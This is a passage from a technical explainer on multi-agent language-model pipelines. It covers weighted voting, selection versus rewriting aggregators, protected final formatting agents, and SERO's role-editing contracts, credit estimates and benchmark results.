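Chen proves the general point and measures it on 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all 67 failed on 5.2% of the questions, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The size of the gap is uncertain because that was only 17 problems out of 330. The practical advice is to grade every model on the same sample of questions and count how often all of them fail. A vote or a judge can't score higher than the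 share of questions that at least one model gets right, but a rewriting aggregator can, because its answer doesn't have to be one of the candidates.

### Weighted votes

An aggregator can give more weight to agents that are more likely to be right. CERA-MoA uses the familiarity scores that its router has already calculated. Jiang and colleagues add up the scores of all agents that gave the same answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. The program then returns the full text of the most familiar agent in the winning group. In this invented example the threshold is 0.6, so the router runs three agents:

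| Agent | Familiarity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 15 |

The answer 15 has a total of 0.40 and beats 12, which has 0.30. The program returns agent 2's text. If the scores had been 0.45, 0.10 and 0.08, the first agent would have outvoted the other two.

When only two agents run, the vote returns the more familiar agent's answer whether or not the other agent agrees, unless the more familiar agent gives no readable answer. Apart from those cases, the vote can't explain why the version of CERA-MoA that always runs two agents scored about two points higher than the version that runs one. The difference more likely comes from training, where running two agents gives each of them more problems to learn from.

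For open-ended tasks, CERA-MoA doesn't vote at all. It returns the most familiar agent's text, so any other responses go unused.

Familiarity is a score for choosing agents, and voting weights need a different scale. For independent solvers answering a two-way question, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). A solver with 90% accuracy gets a weight of about 2.20, and one with 70% accuracy gets 0.85. One 90% solver should therefore outvote two 70% solvers, whose weights total 1.69. If accuracy were used as the weight, the two weaker solvers would win by 1.4 to 0.9, and they would usually be wrong when they disagreed with the stronger one. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) also allow for correlation between models. They report that their two weighting rules consistently beat a plain majority on benchmarks that include MMLU,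 a broad test of knowledge.

### Recalculating the answer or leaving it alone

No weighting scheme helps much when nearly every agent makes the same mistake. In a logic problem from Hu and colleagues, six workers translated nested chains of "not" into Python, and five made the same bracket mistake, so the vote was 5 to 1 for the wrong answer. The aggregator overturned the vote after rerunning the candidate expressions in its own code sandbox. It presumably also compared the translations with the original, since rerunning a faulty translation only repeats the faulty answer.

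Nobody had designed the aggregator as a checker, and some builders prohibit aggregators from acting as one. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) describes a sequential team whose aggregator prompt includes the line "Do NOT attempt to solve the question yourself."

Barring the aggregator from giving its own answer keeps the last call short and makes errors easier to trace, because the answer must come from one of the workers. It also prevents the aggregator from replacing a good answer with a bad one. If three independent solvers reach 78.4% accuracy by vote and the aggregator alone would be right 70% of the time, always returning the aggregator's own solution lowers accuracy to 70%. But under this ban, the aggregator would probably have returned the wrong answer in the 5-to-1 case, since it had little information besides the vote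 count.

Letting the aggregator solve the problem makes sense when it has better evidence than the workers, such as a tool they lack or a way to test their results. It costs more, and it can hide that the workers contribute nothing, which a developer can check by running the aggregator alone. A compromise is to let the aggregator overturn the majority only when it can point to a failed test or a broken requirement. Disagreement alone is much weaker grounds when the aggregator and workers share a backbone, because the aggregator is likely to have the same blind spots.

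### Mixing models or sampling one

Much of the interest in rewriting goes back to Mixture-of-Agents, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Several different models, called proposers, each write a response, and an aggregator model combines them. This can repeat in layers, with each layer receiving the previous layer's responses. Maryanskyy and colleagues recount that the mixed team beat every individual model on benchmarks of open-ended responses such as AlpacaEval 2.0.

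*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) questioned whether mixing models was necessary and proposed Self-MoA, which samples several responses from one strong model and aggregates them. Self-MoA beat the mixed version on many benchmarks, especially when the proposers differed in quality. Mixing models adds variety, but each weaker model lowers the average quality of the responses the aggregator receives.

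Both designs aggregate by rewriting, so neither result shows what mixing does under other forms of aggregation. Maryanskyy and colleagues tested this on 42 tasks, from debugging to poetry, comparing each team's output with a single response from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means judges found the two equally good. Because the same three judge models selected the winning candidates and scored the results, the paper adds scores from two other judges.

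| Team | Aggregation | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | judges select | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Same team | agents vote for a candidate | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Same team | Claude Sonnet rewrites | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Claude Opus three times | judges select | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | judges select | 0.929 | 0.726 |

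Selection did best under both sets of judges, though its lead was smaller under judges that hadn't picked the candidates themselves. Rewriting may have lost partly because Claude Sonnet wrote the combined responses, while the baseline came from Claude Opus, a larger model. The vote was also unusual in that each agent named the best of the three candidates. If every agent names its own candidate, the program breaks the tie at random.

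The result for three copies of Claude Opus also calls for caution, because the independent judges called all 756 comparisons ties, even though the tasks included fiction and poetry. Maryanskyy and colleagues take this as evidence that the copies were interchangeable, but judges that missed real differences would also have called every comparison a tie. The high score of the team with Claude Haiku, a small model, comes from a comparison the researchers hadn't planned.

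*The Majority is not always right* (2025) reports a better result for rewriting, using a trained aggregator. AggLM samples several solutions from one model and passes them to a second copy, which reviews them, corrects steps and writes a final solution. Training rewards the aggregator when the final answer is correct. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems rose from 35% for single solutions to 50% with the aggregator. The trained aggregator also beat majority voting and selection of a solution by 72-billion-parameter scoring models. Its lead over voting was largest when few of the solutions agreed, which is when voting is most likely to miss a correct minority answer.

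Rewriting can work well when the aggregator was trained on the task using answers that a program can check. Poetry and policy advice have no such training signal, so selection is safer there. Chen reports that a varied team of models beats Self-MoA when its members are of similar quality, which fits the 2025 finding. But on tasks with checkable answers, combining models from Chen's pool rarely beat using the single best one unless the system had a strong signal for which model to trust on each question.

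### How an aggregator goes wrong

An aggregator that sees how many agents support each answer may follow the majority without checking it. Hu and colleagues saw something similar in a debate team, where each agent received six nearly identical first-round messages and the second-round responses mostly echoed the majority opinion. On sarcasm questions, the agents sometimes agreed unanimously on a wrong label and gave coherent reasons for it, so an aggregator could not have detected the error from their messages. Showing each distinct answer once, without the count, makes the aggregator look at the reasoning, but it also removes useful evidence when the agents' errors are independent.

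Judges can also favor longer responses, responses in a particular position and their own writing. Maryanskyy and colleagues, who cite earlier work on these biases, shuffled the candidates to counter position bias. Their judges still disagreed widely about the team of three strong models. Claude Sonnet gave it a win rate of 0.958, GPT-5-mini 0.756 and DeepSeek-V3 0.595. Claude Sonnet comes from the same company as Claude Opus, which wrote the baseline and some of the candidates.

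Confidence is a poor guide to correctness for similar reasons. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 GPQA questions and found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude chose the same wrong option, both usually scored high on confidence. The sample is small, with only 12 questions that both models got wrong in the main comparison, but the result suggests that agreement between two confident models from different companies is not proof that their answer is correct.

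Unlike voting or selecting, rewriting can combine parts that don't fit together. In one of the software teams that Hu and colleagues traced, the architect called for a refactoring that conflicted with the project manager's limits on scope. The engineer tried to follow both instructions and wrote a patch that satisfied neither. Similarly, a merged itinerary might visit Oslo twice and miss Rome. Checking each leg separately would not reveal the error, so the system has to check the merged plan again for the required cities and total length, even if every candidate passed.

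## Why the agent that writes the final format is protected

A merged plan can pass every check on its content and still score zero, because the parser reads only text in the form it expects. *From Agents to Edges* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version of this rule. Its four agents answer questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from several articles. The last agent must return a JSON object (labelled data written as text) with a status, the answer and the sentences that support it. If a citation is malformed, or points to a sentence the last agent never received, the response scores zero even when the answer is right.

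### The arithmetic of unreadable answers

If format errors are independent of content errors, the score is a product:

score = share of answers with the right content × share of answers that parse

If a system gets the content right 60% of the time and 90% of its answers are readable, it scores 54%. Raising the readable share to 99% increases the score to 59.4%. Better planning alone would have to raise content accuracy from 60% to 66% to achieve the same score. But better formatting alone cannot raise the score above 60%, because the other 40% of answers have the wrong content.

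Content errors and formatting errors may not be independent. The score is 60% if every unreadable answer was also wrong, which leaves a formatter nothing to recover, and 50% if every unreadable answer was right. Hard problems probably cause both kinds of error, which would make the loss smaller than the formula predicts. The gain from a formatter also depends on how often the content is right. A nine-point improvement in parsing adds 1.8 points to the score when 20% of answers are right and 8.1 points when 90% are.

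Lin and colleagues report enough data to separate the two kinds of loss. Their method, PACO, rewrites the instructions on both sides of a handoff, and they compare it with GEPA, an earlier prompt optimizer. All agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. The F1 scores give partial credit for incomplete matches, and any response without a valid answer scores zero.

| Test set | Valid answers, PACO | Valid answers, GEPA | PACO's lead in F1 | Part from questions both answered validly | Part from questions only one answered validly |
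|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 91.5% | 89.3% | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| DROP | 88.5% | 92.8% | 5.86 | 7.98 | −2.12 |
| MuSiQue | 60.0% | 59.8% | 0.56 | 1.33 | −0.77 |

Nearly half of PACO's lead on HotpotQA came from returning a valid answer more often. On DROP, PACO returned fewer valid answers than GEPA, and its lead came from the content of its answers. The 40% of invalid responses on MuSiQue can't all be attributed to formatting errors, because the last agent may also declare that its evidence is insufficient.

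### What protection consists of

In SERO, Ge and Guo store each role as a card with a protection flag. They set the flag on the aggregator's card, and the program that assembles the team gives the aggregator further privileges. The flag and these privileges together maintain the output contract, one of five contracts that every edit must preserve.

| Rule for the aggregator | What it prevents |
|---|---|
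| No edit may delete it | An edit that helps on one task removes the format from all the others |
| The program adds it after choosing the specialists, outside their limit | Roles that look more relevant to the task crowd it out |
| Every other role on the team sends it a message | The only correct draft never reaches the agent that writes the answer |
| It is the only endpoint | The parser receives two competing answers, or none |
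| Its card states the required format | The team ends with a sensible summary that the parser can't read |

The ban on deletion stops SERO from removing the aggregator on the evidence of a single task. SERO tries an edit on one training task and keeps it if the score on that task rises. Suppose the trip specialist drafts a correct, well-formatted itinerary and the aggregator picks a worse one. Deleting the aggregator might raise the score on that task from zero to full marks, so SERO would keep the deletion. The team would then have no agent to reduce its notes to one line on the next calendar problem. With only 30 NaturalPlan tasks for training, SERO might not detect the damage.

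The aggregator's reserved place matters because SERO chooses roles partly by how closely their prompts match the task. The OlympiadBench aggregator's prompt is about selecting and formatting a result, so without a reserved place it could easily be passed over for a role whose prompt is about solving equations.

To keep the communication graph sparse, SERO by default lets each role send its output to at most two later roles, but the aggregator is an exception and receives every role's output. In a team of five roles plus the aggregator, a specialist may therefore reach only two other roles, while the aggregator still reads all five outputs.

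### Deletion, rewriting and bypassing

A system can keep its final agent and still lose the format if an edit rewrites the agent's prompt or another agent's text reaches the parser first. SERO has an explicit rule against deleting its final agent, the aggregator. It also builds the graph so that the answer always comes from the aggregator, even when a validator's objection leads to a second version, so another agent's text can't reach the parser first.

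SERO can only add a role, remove a role or do nothing, so the aggregator's prompt stays as its developers wrote it even without a rule against rewriting. In a system that rewrites prompts, banning deletion of the role would help little, because a rewrite could still remove its format instructions. Wahi's code check addresses this by rejecting any new prompt that has lost its output contract.

PACO may rewrite the part of the last agent's prompt that covers how to read incoming messages, but the agent's role instructions and output schema (the list of required fields and their types) stay fixed. Even so, much of what PACO learned for the last handoff concerns format. The new instructions require each citation to contain exactly a title and a sentence number, and forbid an alternative field name that the original instructions had suggested. The agent before the last one therefore also affects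 whether the answer is readable.

None of these rules guarantees that the final text is correctly formatted. Ge and Guo do not describe a step where SERO parses the aggregator's answer and rejects it if parsing fails. Their contract ensures that an agent with the right instructions writes the answer, but a language model can still fail to follow them.

### Does protection raise accuracy?

Ge and Guo tested SERO without protection on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, in one run with random seed 44. Their third benchmark, TableBench, consists of questions about tables.

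| Measure | SERO, seed 44 | Without protection | Loss | SERO's range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 65.37% | 64.35% | 1.02 | 64.06–66.02% |
| TableBench | 64.95% | 63.32% | 1.63 | 61.81–64.95% |
| NaturalPlan, partial | 81.31% | 80.04% | 1.27 | 80.07–81.31% |
| NaturalPlan, exact | 57.33% | 56.11% | 1.22 | 56.44–57.33% |

On OlympiadBench and TableBench, the unprotected result is within the full system's range. On NaturalPlan it is just below that range, by 0.03 points on the partial score and 0.33 on the exact score, which is three problems out of 900. Seed 44 was SERO's best seed on three of the four measures. Compared with the average of all three seeds, the losses shrink to 0.80, 0.16, 0.67 and 0.67 points.

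The paper also doesn't specify what the test switched off. Its results table has one column for protection and validation together, so this version may have lost the ban on deletion, the aggregator's reserved place, the validator's repairs or all of them. An exact score of 56% suggests that most answers still had a readable form, so either the aggregator was still there or other roles wrote the format well enough without it.

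On NaturalPlan, the ban on deletion probably had no effect, because the full system made no lasting change to its roles there with Gemini in any of the three runs. Another variant, which couldn't change its roles, had the same roles as the full system but scored 1.11 points lower on the exact measure, so differences of about a point can arise with no change to the roles. A separate experiment on the size of SERO's controller reports an exact score of 48.78% for what appears to be the same setup that scored 57.33% here, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

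This ablation is therefore very weak evidence that protection raises accuracy. The case for protection rests on the design, because the ban has almost no downside and prevents an edit that could ruin every answer. A direct test would count how often SERO tries to delete the aggregator and compare the share of answers that parse with and without the ban.

### Fixed final steps in other systems

Feng and colleagues end all five of their multi-agent layouts with the same final node, which puts the answer in the format the benchmark requires, such as a letter in parentheses, a boxed number or code between two markers. In the star layout, for example, a planner divides the problem among three agents and consolidates their reports into "a single coherent analysis", which the final node then turns into an answer. The router chooses the model for this node, as it does for every other call, and a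 weak choice could spoil good work by the rest of the team.

*Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) relies on checks instead of a protected role. Its system designs a new team for each task and gives every agent an input and output schema. It checks each output against the schema and other requirements before passing it on. If an agent received good input and still failed, the agent tries again with the verifier's feedback. If the schema is wrong, the system redesigns that part of the team. An agent that writes the final format can therefore be replaced if its successor passes the checks.

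In one example, four agents complete a Python function. The third writes the code as a single block, with the exact function signature from the request, and the fourth returns only pass or fail. The agent that writes the final format doesn't have to run last, as long as later agents can't change its text.

For competition mathematics, Xu and Tai describe separate agents for symbolic work, checking and extracting the answer. With GPT-4o-mini, their system, Meta-Agent, scored 69.6% on selected hard problems from the MATH benchmark, compared with 56.2% for AFlow. They credit the gain to all three kinds of agent and don't test answer extraction alone. On DROP, removing verification lowered the score by 7.1 points in a single run, but that step checks behavior as well as schemas, so this result doesn't isolate the value of a formatter either.

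### Alternatives to a formatting agent

A language model is only one way to produce a required format, and for rigid formats it is seldom the most reliable.

| Method | What it ensures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting agent | an attempt at the format, even from untidy input | may disobey, or change the content |
| Constrained decoding | text that follows a grammar, if the output isn't cut off | can force an answer when none is valid |
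| Code formatter | the same form every time | needs the content as data |
| Retry on parse failure | another attempt after each unreadable answer | repeats systematic errors |

At each step as a model writes, constrained decoding sets the probability of any next token that would break the grammar to zero. After "Monday, 13:", for example, the grammar might allow only the digits 0 to 5. This ensures a valid time, but it doesn't check whether Ana and Ben are free. The method also requires control over the model's decoding, or a provider that offers constrained decoding.

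A code formatter takes data from the model and writes the text itself. For the Oslo trip, it would need only the order of the cities and the length of each stay (Oslo 2, Vienna 2, Rome 3). It would then calculate the dates by the auditor's rule and print the visit and flight lines. The trip specialist got only the dates wrong, so this formatter would have produced the correct itinerary without an auditor. Code can therefore prevent some content errors as well as formatting errors when the format contains values that can be calculated from others.

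Retrying is simple if the parser is available while the system runs. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of being readable, retrying each failure once raises the share of readable answers to 99%, with an average of 1.1 calls per answer. Giving the model the parser's error message may help further. But if the model has misunderstood the format, it is likely to repeat the mistake.

One of Ge and Guo's baselines gives a rough idea of how much retrying could recover on NaturalPlan. It samples three answers from a single agent and votes, ignoring any answer the program can't read, so a readable answer can replace an unreadable one, as in a retry. On Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the baseline's exact score was 30.5%, compared with 31.0% for a single answer. Occasional format errors probably cause few of that agent's failures, although this comparison wouldn't reveal an error repeated in all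 three samples.

These methods also work together. An agent can extract the data under a constrained schema, code can write the final text, and the parser can trigger a retry if a field is missing. Free prose, such as a consultation summary, leaves more for a formatting agent to do.

### Format demands during reasoning

A separate formatter would have another advantage if strict formats made models reason worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B and found that reasoning accuracy fell when the models had to answer in formats such as JSON. Stricter formats generally did more harm. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it committed to an answer before working it out. One remedy the researchers tested was to let the model answer in ordinary language and then convert the answer to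 the required format, as a final formatter does.

Later tests suggest that the effect of a required format depends on how it is applied. The company .txt, which develops software for constrained decoding, replied the same year in *Say What You Mean*. In its tests with Llama 3 8B and revised prompts, structured output scored slightly higher on three of the reasoning tasks. In *CRANE* (2025), Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues argued that a grammar that allows only the final answer limits what a model can compute, because it leaves no room for intermediate steps. Their method lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only to the parts that need it. It improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on symbolic reasoning tests.

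These experiments used small or older models. Current reasoning models usually work through a problem before they write the constrained answer, which should remove much of the difficulty. For models that don't, putting a reasoning field before the answer may work as well as adding a second agent.

*From Agents to Edges* reports newer results on messages between agents. All three handoffs started with a suggested record of labelled fields, which PACO could change. It ended up using ordinary language for the first two handoffs and a typed record only for the last. This fits the advice to leave the format until late, but it comes from one search that also changed many other instructions. In the same comparison, PACT, a fixed protocol of compact records, scored 46.4% on HotpotQA without any optimization, against 30.0% for the original instructions. Structure between agents can therefore help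 when the records hold the right information.

SERO's prompts don't separate reasoning from formatting, because several specialists have to draft in the final format. The aggregator often only has to choose a draft and remove the surrounding text. Any gain from the aggregator is therefore poor evidence for letting specialists reason in free text.

### Drawbacks of a fixed final agent

When every answer passes through one agent, that agent's failures affect every task. Two of the multi-round routers that Feng and colleagues tested, in which one small model combines all the answers, scored 13.0% and 14.0% on general text tasks. For multiple-choice questions, the combining prompt specifies a letter inside answer tags, whereas the benchmark's instruction calls for a letter in parentheses. The paper doesn't report how many answers were unreadable, so the low scores could come from poor combining,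 the format or both.

A formatter can also change a right answer, for example by copying 13:30 as 13:00. The parser accepts the result, so the error goes unnoticed. Suppose a formatter raises the share of readable answers from 90% to 99% but makes 2% of right answers wrong. If the content is right 60% of the time, the score rises from 54% (0.6 × 0.90) to 58.2% (0.6 × 0.99 × 0.98). The gain disappears when the formatter corrupts about 9% of right answers, or only about 1% if 98% of answers were already readable. As with validators, a formatter that helped an older model can therefore harm a newer one.

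The risk that the final agent will change a value by mistake grows as it takes on more tasks. SERO's aggregator chooses among candidates and applies repairs in addition to formatting, so a changed value may be a deliberate correction or a mistake. If the formatter is not allowed to change content, code can extract the values from its input and output and reject any difference.

Fixed formats can also leave an agent no way to decline. NaturalPlan's calendar format is a single line with a proposed time. This works for a benchmark in which every problem has a solution, but an office calendar may have no free slot, and an agent that must fill the line will propose a bad one. PACO's learned instructions similarly tell the second-to-last agent never to leave the answer empty, although the last agent's fixed instructions allow it to report insufficient evidence. The scorer gives zero for a missing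 answer, which may have led the search to favor guessing.

Finally, the application may change. If a calendar program starts to require a date instead of a weekday, SERO's protected aggregator will keep writing "Monday". The editing procedure can't delete the aggregator or rewrite its prompt, so a person has to update the card and any specialist prompts that repeat the old format. When Lin and colleagues moved their HotpotQA team to DROP and MuSiQue, they kept the agents' prompts and used fixed code to convert the final output for each new scorer. That works as long as the old output contains everything the new application needs. Code can't work out a date from a weekday alone, so the calendar program requires a change to the contract itself.

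## Changing the set of roles without breaking the pipeline

A new date format requires changing only one instruction, but other changes in the work require a new role. If travellers start giving a budget, a team with roles for routes, dates and meetings has no role for adding up prices, and a router can only choose among existing roles. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *MetaGen* that a team with a fixed graph can't reorganize when an early result turns out to be wrong. Lin and colleagues found in *Unified-MAS* that teams built automatically from only general-purpose agents did worse in fields such as law than teams people had designed for those fields.

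If a program can edit the roles freely, deleting one, such as the aggregator, may help on one task and ruin later ones. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a deployed system should therefore treat every change to itself as a proposal for a test or a human reviewer to accept or reject. SERO, the system in *Roles with Rails*, applies this idea to a pool of roles.

### Role cards and the five contracts

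SERO stores each role as a card with eight fields: a name, a system prompt, a list of capability tags, a capability family, a communication protocol, a sampling temperature, a role type and a protection flag. The Trip Flight Route Planner's card, for example, has the family "trip-routing", the type "specialist" and a temperature of zero. Its protocol is to return feasible city orders and notes on the flights. Because the family and type are separate fields, ordinary code can check, without interpreting any prompts, whether a proposed deletion would leave the pool with no trip router.

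Every edit must preserve five contracts:

| Contract | What must stay true | How SERO enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | every required skill family has at least one role | blocks deletion of the last role in a family |
| Communication | messages pass between roles without loops | draws arrows only from earlier roles to later ones |
| Validation | a checker is available when repair is switched on | reserves a slot and keeps a minimum number of validators |
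| Aggregation | one protected role gives the final answer | blocks its deletion and adds it to every team |
| Output protocol | the answer has the form the parser expects | states the form on the aggregator's card |

These rules check only that the right kinds of role exist, not that they work. The communication protocol is an English sentence that the graph-building algorithm doesn't take as input. Two roles could therefore satisfy every rule the code tests and still exchange messages that neither can use.

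The validation contract also had limited effect on NaturalPlan, where the slot reserved for validators was apparently empty and SERO's repair step probably never ran. The NaturalPlan pool includes a Cross-Task Constraint Validator, but its card lists its type as "specialist", so it isn't eligible for that slot. With Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, NaturalPlan teams always had six roles (the limit of five plus the aggregator), while teams on the other two benchmarks had about seven.

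### Three measures of credit

SERO estimates a role's value in three ways. The cheapest, fast credit, uses the messages from a single run. A sentence encoder turns the role's message, the task and the average of the team's messages into vectors, and the program compares them:

fast credit = β × (similarity of message and task) + (1 − β) × (similarity of message and team average)

With β = 0.5 and similarities of 0.8 and 0.9, a role gets a credit of 0.85. This calculation takes no extra model calls, but it measures relevance and agreement, and an answer can have both and still be wrong. If four roles miscount the flight days and a fifth counts them correctly, the fifth role's answer is further from the average, so that role may get the lowest credit.

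Leave-one-out credit measures usefulness more directly. The program runs a task with the full pool, runs it again without the role, and takes the difference:

leave-one-out credit = score with the role − score without it

A single task can mislead, so the program keeps a running average, called historical credit:

new historical credit = (1 − μ) × old historical credit + μ × leave-one-out credit

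Ge and Guo set μ to 0.2 for Gemini on NaturalPlan. If a role has a historical credit of 0.10 and removing it lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4, its new credit is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. If μ were 0.05, as they set it for GPT-4o-mini, the new credit would be 0.115.

Leave-one-out credit is known to undervalue duplicate roles. If either of two roles can do a job alone, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero credit even though the team needs one of them. The method also takes a lot of computation, since testing nine removable roles on three tasks requires 27 extra team runs, or about 160 calls with a team of six. SERO therefore updates the credit only at intervals, every 20 training tasks for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini.

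### Who reads whom

Historical credit helps determine which roles join a team, through the formula described under routers. Roles that read the task come first, followed by specialists and then validators. Within each group, the role with the most fast credit goes first.

The program then draws arrows from earlier roles to later ones. Each role keeps to the limit of two recipients besides the aggregator, and it receives messages from at most half as many roles as there are on the team, leaving out the aggregator and rounding down. For five roles, this gives:

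| Role | Receives messages from |
|---|---|
| 1 | nobody |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 3 and 4 |
| Aggregator | all five |

SERO can run two roles in parallel when neither depends on the other, but with five roles, each waits for the one before it. A NaturalPlan team of six therefore makes six calls in sequence, whereas the hand-designed graph runs its three specialists in parallel.

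### One edit, step by step

A small neural network, the controller, proposes changes to the pool. It is a contextual bandit, a program that looks at a situation, picks one action and immediately receives a reward, without planning further ahead. Its input describes the task and the draft answer, the prompts of the current team, and the spread of credit across the pool. The backbone's weights never change. Each training step works as follows:

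1. The current team answers a training task, and the program scores the answer.
2. The controller chooses to add a role, remove one or do nothing.
3. For an addition, a language model writes a new card, using the role with the highest historical credit as its starting point. Code rejects cards that lack required fields, nearly duplicate an existing prompt or crowd one skill family.
4. If the edited pool keeps all five contracts, a team from that pool answers the same task.
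5. The reward is the new score minus the old one. If it is high enough, the edit stays. Otherwise the program restores the old pool and its credit, and the controller still learns from the reward.

In an invented example, the pool has nine roles and a limit of ten. On the Oslo trip, the current team puts the traveller in the right city on three of five days, for a partial score of 0.6. The controller chooses to add a role, and the language model writes a card for a Flight-Day Checker. The card is complete and new, and every skill family still has a role. The new team gets all five days right, so the reward is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the checker stays. Its historical credit starts at zero. If the score falls from 1.0 to 0.8 in a later test without the checker, its credit rises to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

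Suppose the controller had instead proposed removing the only role that finds calendar slots. On a trip problem, that role outputs only "not a calendar task", so removing it could make room for a better trip role and raise the score to 0.8. The edit would pass the score rule, but the capability contract would block it.

The score rule also has an exception during a warm-up phase on OlympiadBench and TableBench, when an added role stays as long as the score doesn't fall. Adding one role often doesn't change whether an answer is right, so a tie is easy to get. Both pools started with seven roles, and the limit for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini was ten. All 12 runs with these models and benchmarks ended with nine or ten roles, some of which may never have raised a score.

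Even a strict rule is unreliable when it is based on one task. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) reran an unchanged team of agents, and the outcome changed on about a third of their validation problems. If half of those changes are improvements, a useless edit has a one-in-six chance of appearing to help. A system that tried ten useless edits would then accept at least one 84% of the time. SERO's NaturalPlan roles run at a temperature of zero, so their outcomes should vary less.

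Hwang and colleagues test each change to a team on 20 held-out problems and undo it only if the new team does clearly worse, for example if it solves 8 or fewer when the old team solved 10. This is still a rough test, since a team with a true success rate of 50% would score that low about a quarter of the time. SERO's main rule is instead to reject a change unless it looks helpful, which is safer for a pool that will serve every later task. SERO would be safer still if it also tested each change on 20 problems.

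### Results on three small models

Ge and Guo tested SERO on three small backbones from 2024 and 2025. On NaturalPlan they used 30 tasks for training and 900 for testing, and ran every system with three random seeds. The averages below cover four scores: partial and exact on NaturalPlan, plus one each for OlympiadBench and TableBench. The frozen pool starts with the same roles as SERO and runs teams the same way, but it learns nothing from the training tasks.

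| Backbone | Score (%) | One call | Hand-designed graph | Frozen pool | SERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | average | 39.33 | 41.97 | 44.12 | 45.63 |
| | NaturalPlan exact | 22.11 | 21.11 | 28.15 | 30.37 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | average | 47.56 | 61.02 | 57.13 | 66.53 |
| | NaturalPlan exact | 30.96 | 54.70 | 43.93 | 56.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | average | 31.23 | 40.54 | 39.34 | 39.84 |
| | NaturalPlan exact | 13.81 | 20.30 | 13.59 | 14.96 |

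Dividing the work doesn't always help. On GPT-4o-mini, the seven-agent graph from the Oslo example scores one point lower than a single call for exactly correct answers on NaturalPlan. Its partial score is almost six points higher, so its plans are closer to the answer key on average.

Most of SERO's gain over a single call comes from the frozen pool, before any learning, on GPT-4o-mini (4.8 of 6.3 points) and Qwen3-8B (8.1 of 8.6). Learning adds a lot only on Gemini, about 9.4 points on top of the frozen pool's 9.6.

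The hand-designed graph has a higher average than SERO on only one backbone, Qwen3-8B, and only because the average counts NaturalPlan twice. If each benchmark counts once, SERO leads by 0.9 points using NaturalPlan's partial score and by 1.9 using its exact score. On NaturalPlan itself, the hand-designed graph is clearly better for this model.

SERO used 6.31 calls and about 7,485 tokens per test task, compared with one call and 1,212 tokens for the single agent. The hand-designed graph used nearly the same amount as SERO, so comparing those two is fair in terms of test-time compute. Comparing SERO with single agents is unfair because the strongest single-agent baseline, which took three samples and a vote, used only about 3,635 tokens, and no baseline gave one agent the text of all the role cards. The token counts also exclude SERO's training.

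A larger backbone made a much bigger difference than learning did on Qwen3-8B. In a separate test within SERO, replacing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B raised the exact score on NaturalPlan from 15.2% to 39.0%. That test has no single-agent scores for the larger model, so it's unclear whether SERO's advantage over a single agent grows or shrinks with model size.

### Learned credit or new roles?

Four versions of the system on Gemini, all with seed 44, separate the effect of learned credit from the effect of editing the pool. These are their exact scores on NaturalPlan:

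| | Without learned credit | With learned credit |
|---|---|---|
| Role set frozen | 44.00% | 56.22% |
| Role set open to edits | 44.11% | 57.33% |

Across all the measures in SERO's ablation, removing learned credit lowers scores by up to 13.22 points, while freezing the role set so that roles can't be edited lowers them by only 0.30 to 1.51 points. Most of what SERO learns therefore seems to be which roles to use and in what order.

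New roles couldn't have contributed on NaturalPlan with GPT-4o-mini or Gemini. The pool started with ten roles, the limit for these models, so SERO had no room to add one. Each role was the only one in its skill family, so the capability contract should have blocked removals too. SERO made no lasting edit in any of the six runs.

Credit changed which roles took part. In Gemini's three NaturalPlan runs, three or four of the ten roles did not join a team on any of the 900 test problems. The capability contract doesn't prevent this, because it keeps a skill in the pool without ensuring that a role with that skill joins the team.

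The estimated effect of credit may also rest on little data. SERO stops training early if the pool has hardly changed over 24 tasks, so each role on NaturalPlan probably had only a few leave-one-out tests. Scores there also vary for reasons unrelated to new roles. When Ge and Guo changed only the size of the controller, the exact score ranged from 48.8% to 56.1%, although the controller had almost no edits available. The score without credit, 44.1%, is below that range, so credit probably helps, but the estimated gain of 13 points is uncertain.

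On NaturalPlan, Ge and Guo report exact scores of 53.67% for the hand-designed graph, 44.67% for random editing and 44.11% for SERO without credit, one of the reduced versions of SERO. These figures contradict their claim that the hand-designed graph, the frozen pool and random editing all score below every reduced version.

SERO did add roles on the other benchmarks, with mixed results. Fourteen added roles remained in the pool on both OlympiadBench and TableBench. Qwen3-8B used all of them on OlympiadBench, but the test teams used none on TableBench. SERO still scored 1.4 points above the frozen pool there, so something other than the new roles produced that difference.

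### Random edits

Ge and Guo also tried editing the pool at random. After each training task, this version adds a role, removes one or does nothing, with equal probability, and it keeps any change regardless of the effect on the score. It still can't delete a protected role, but it may delete the last role in a skill family.

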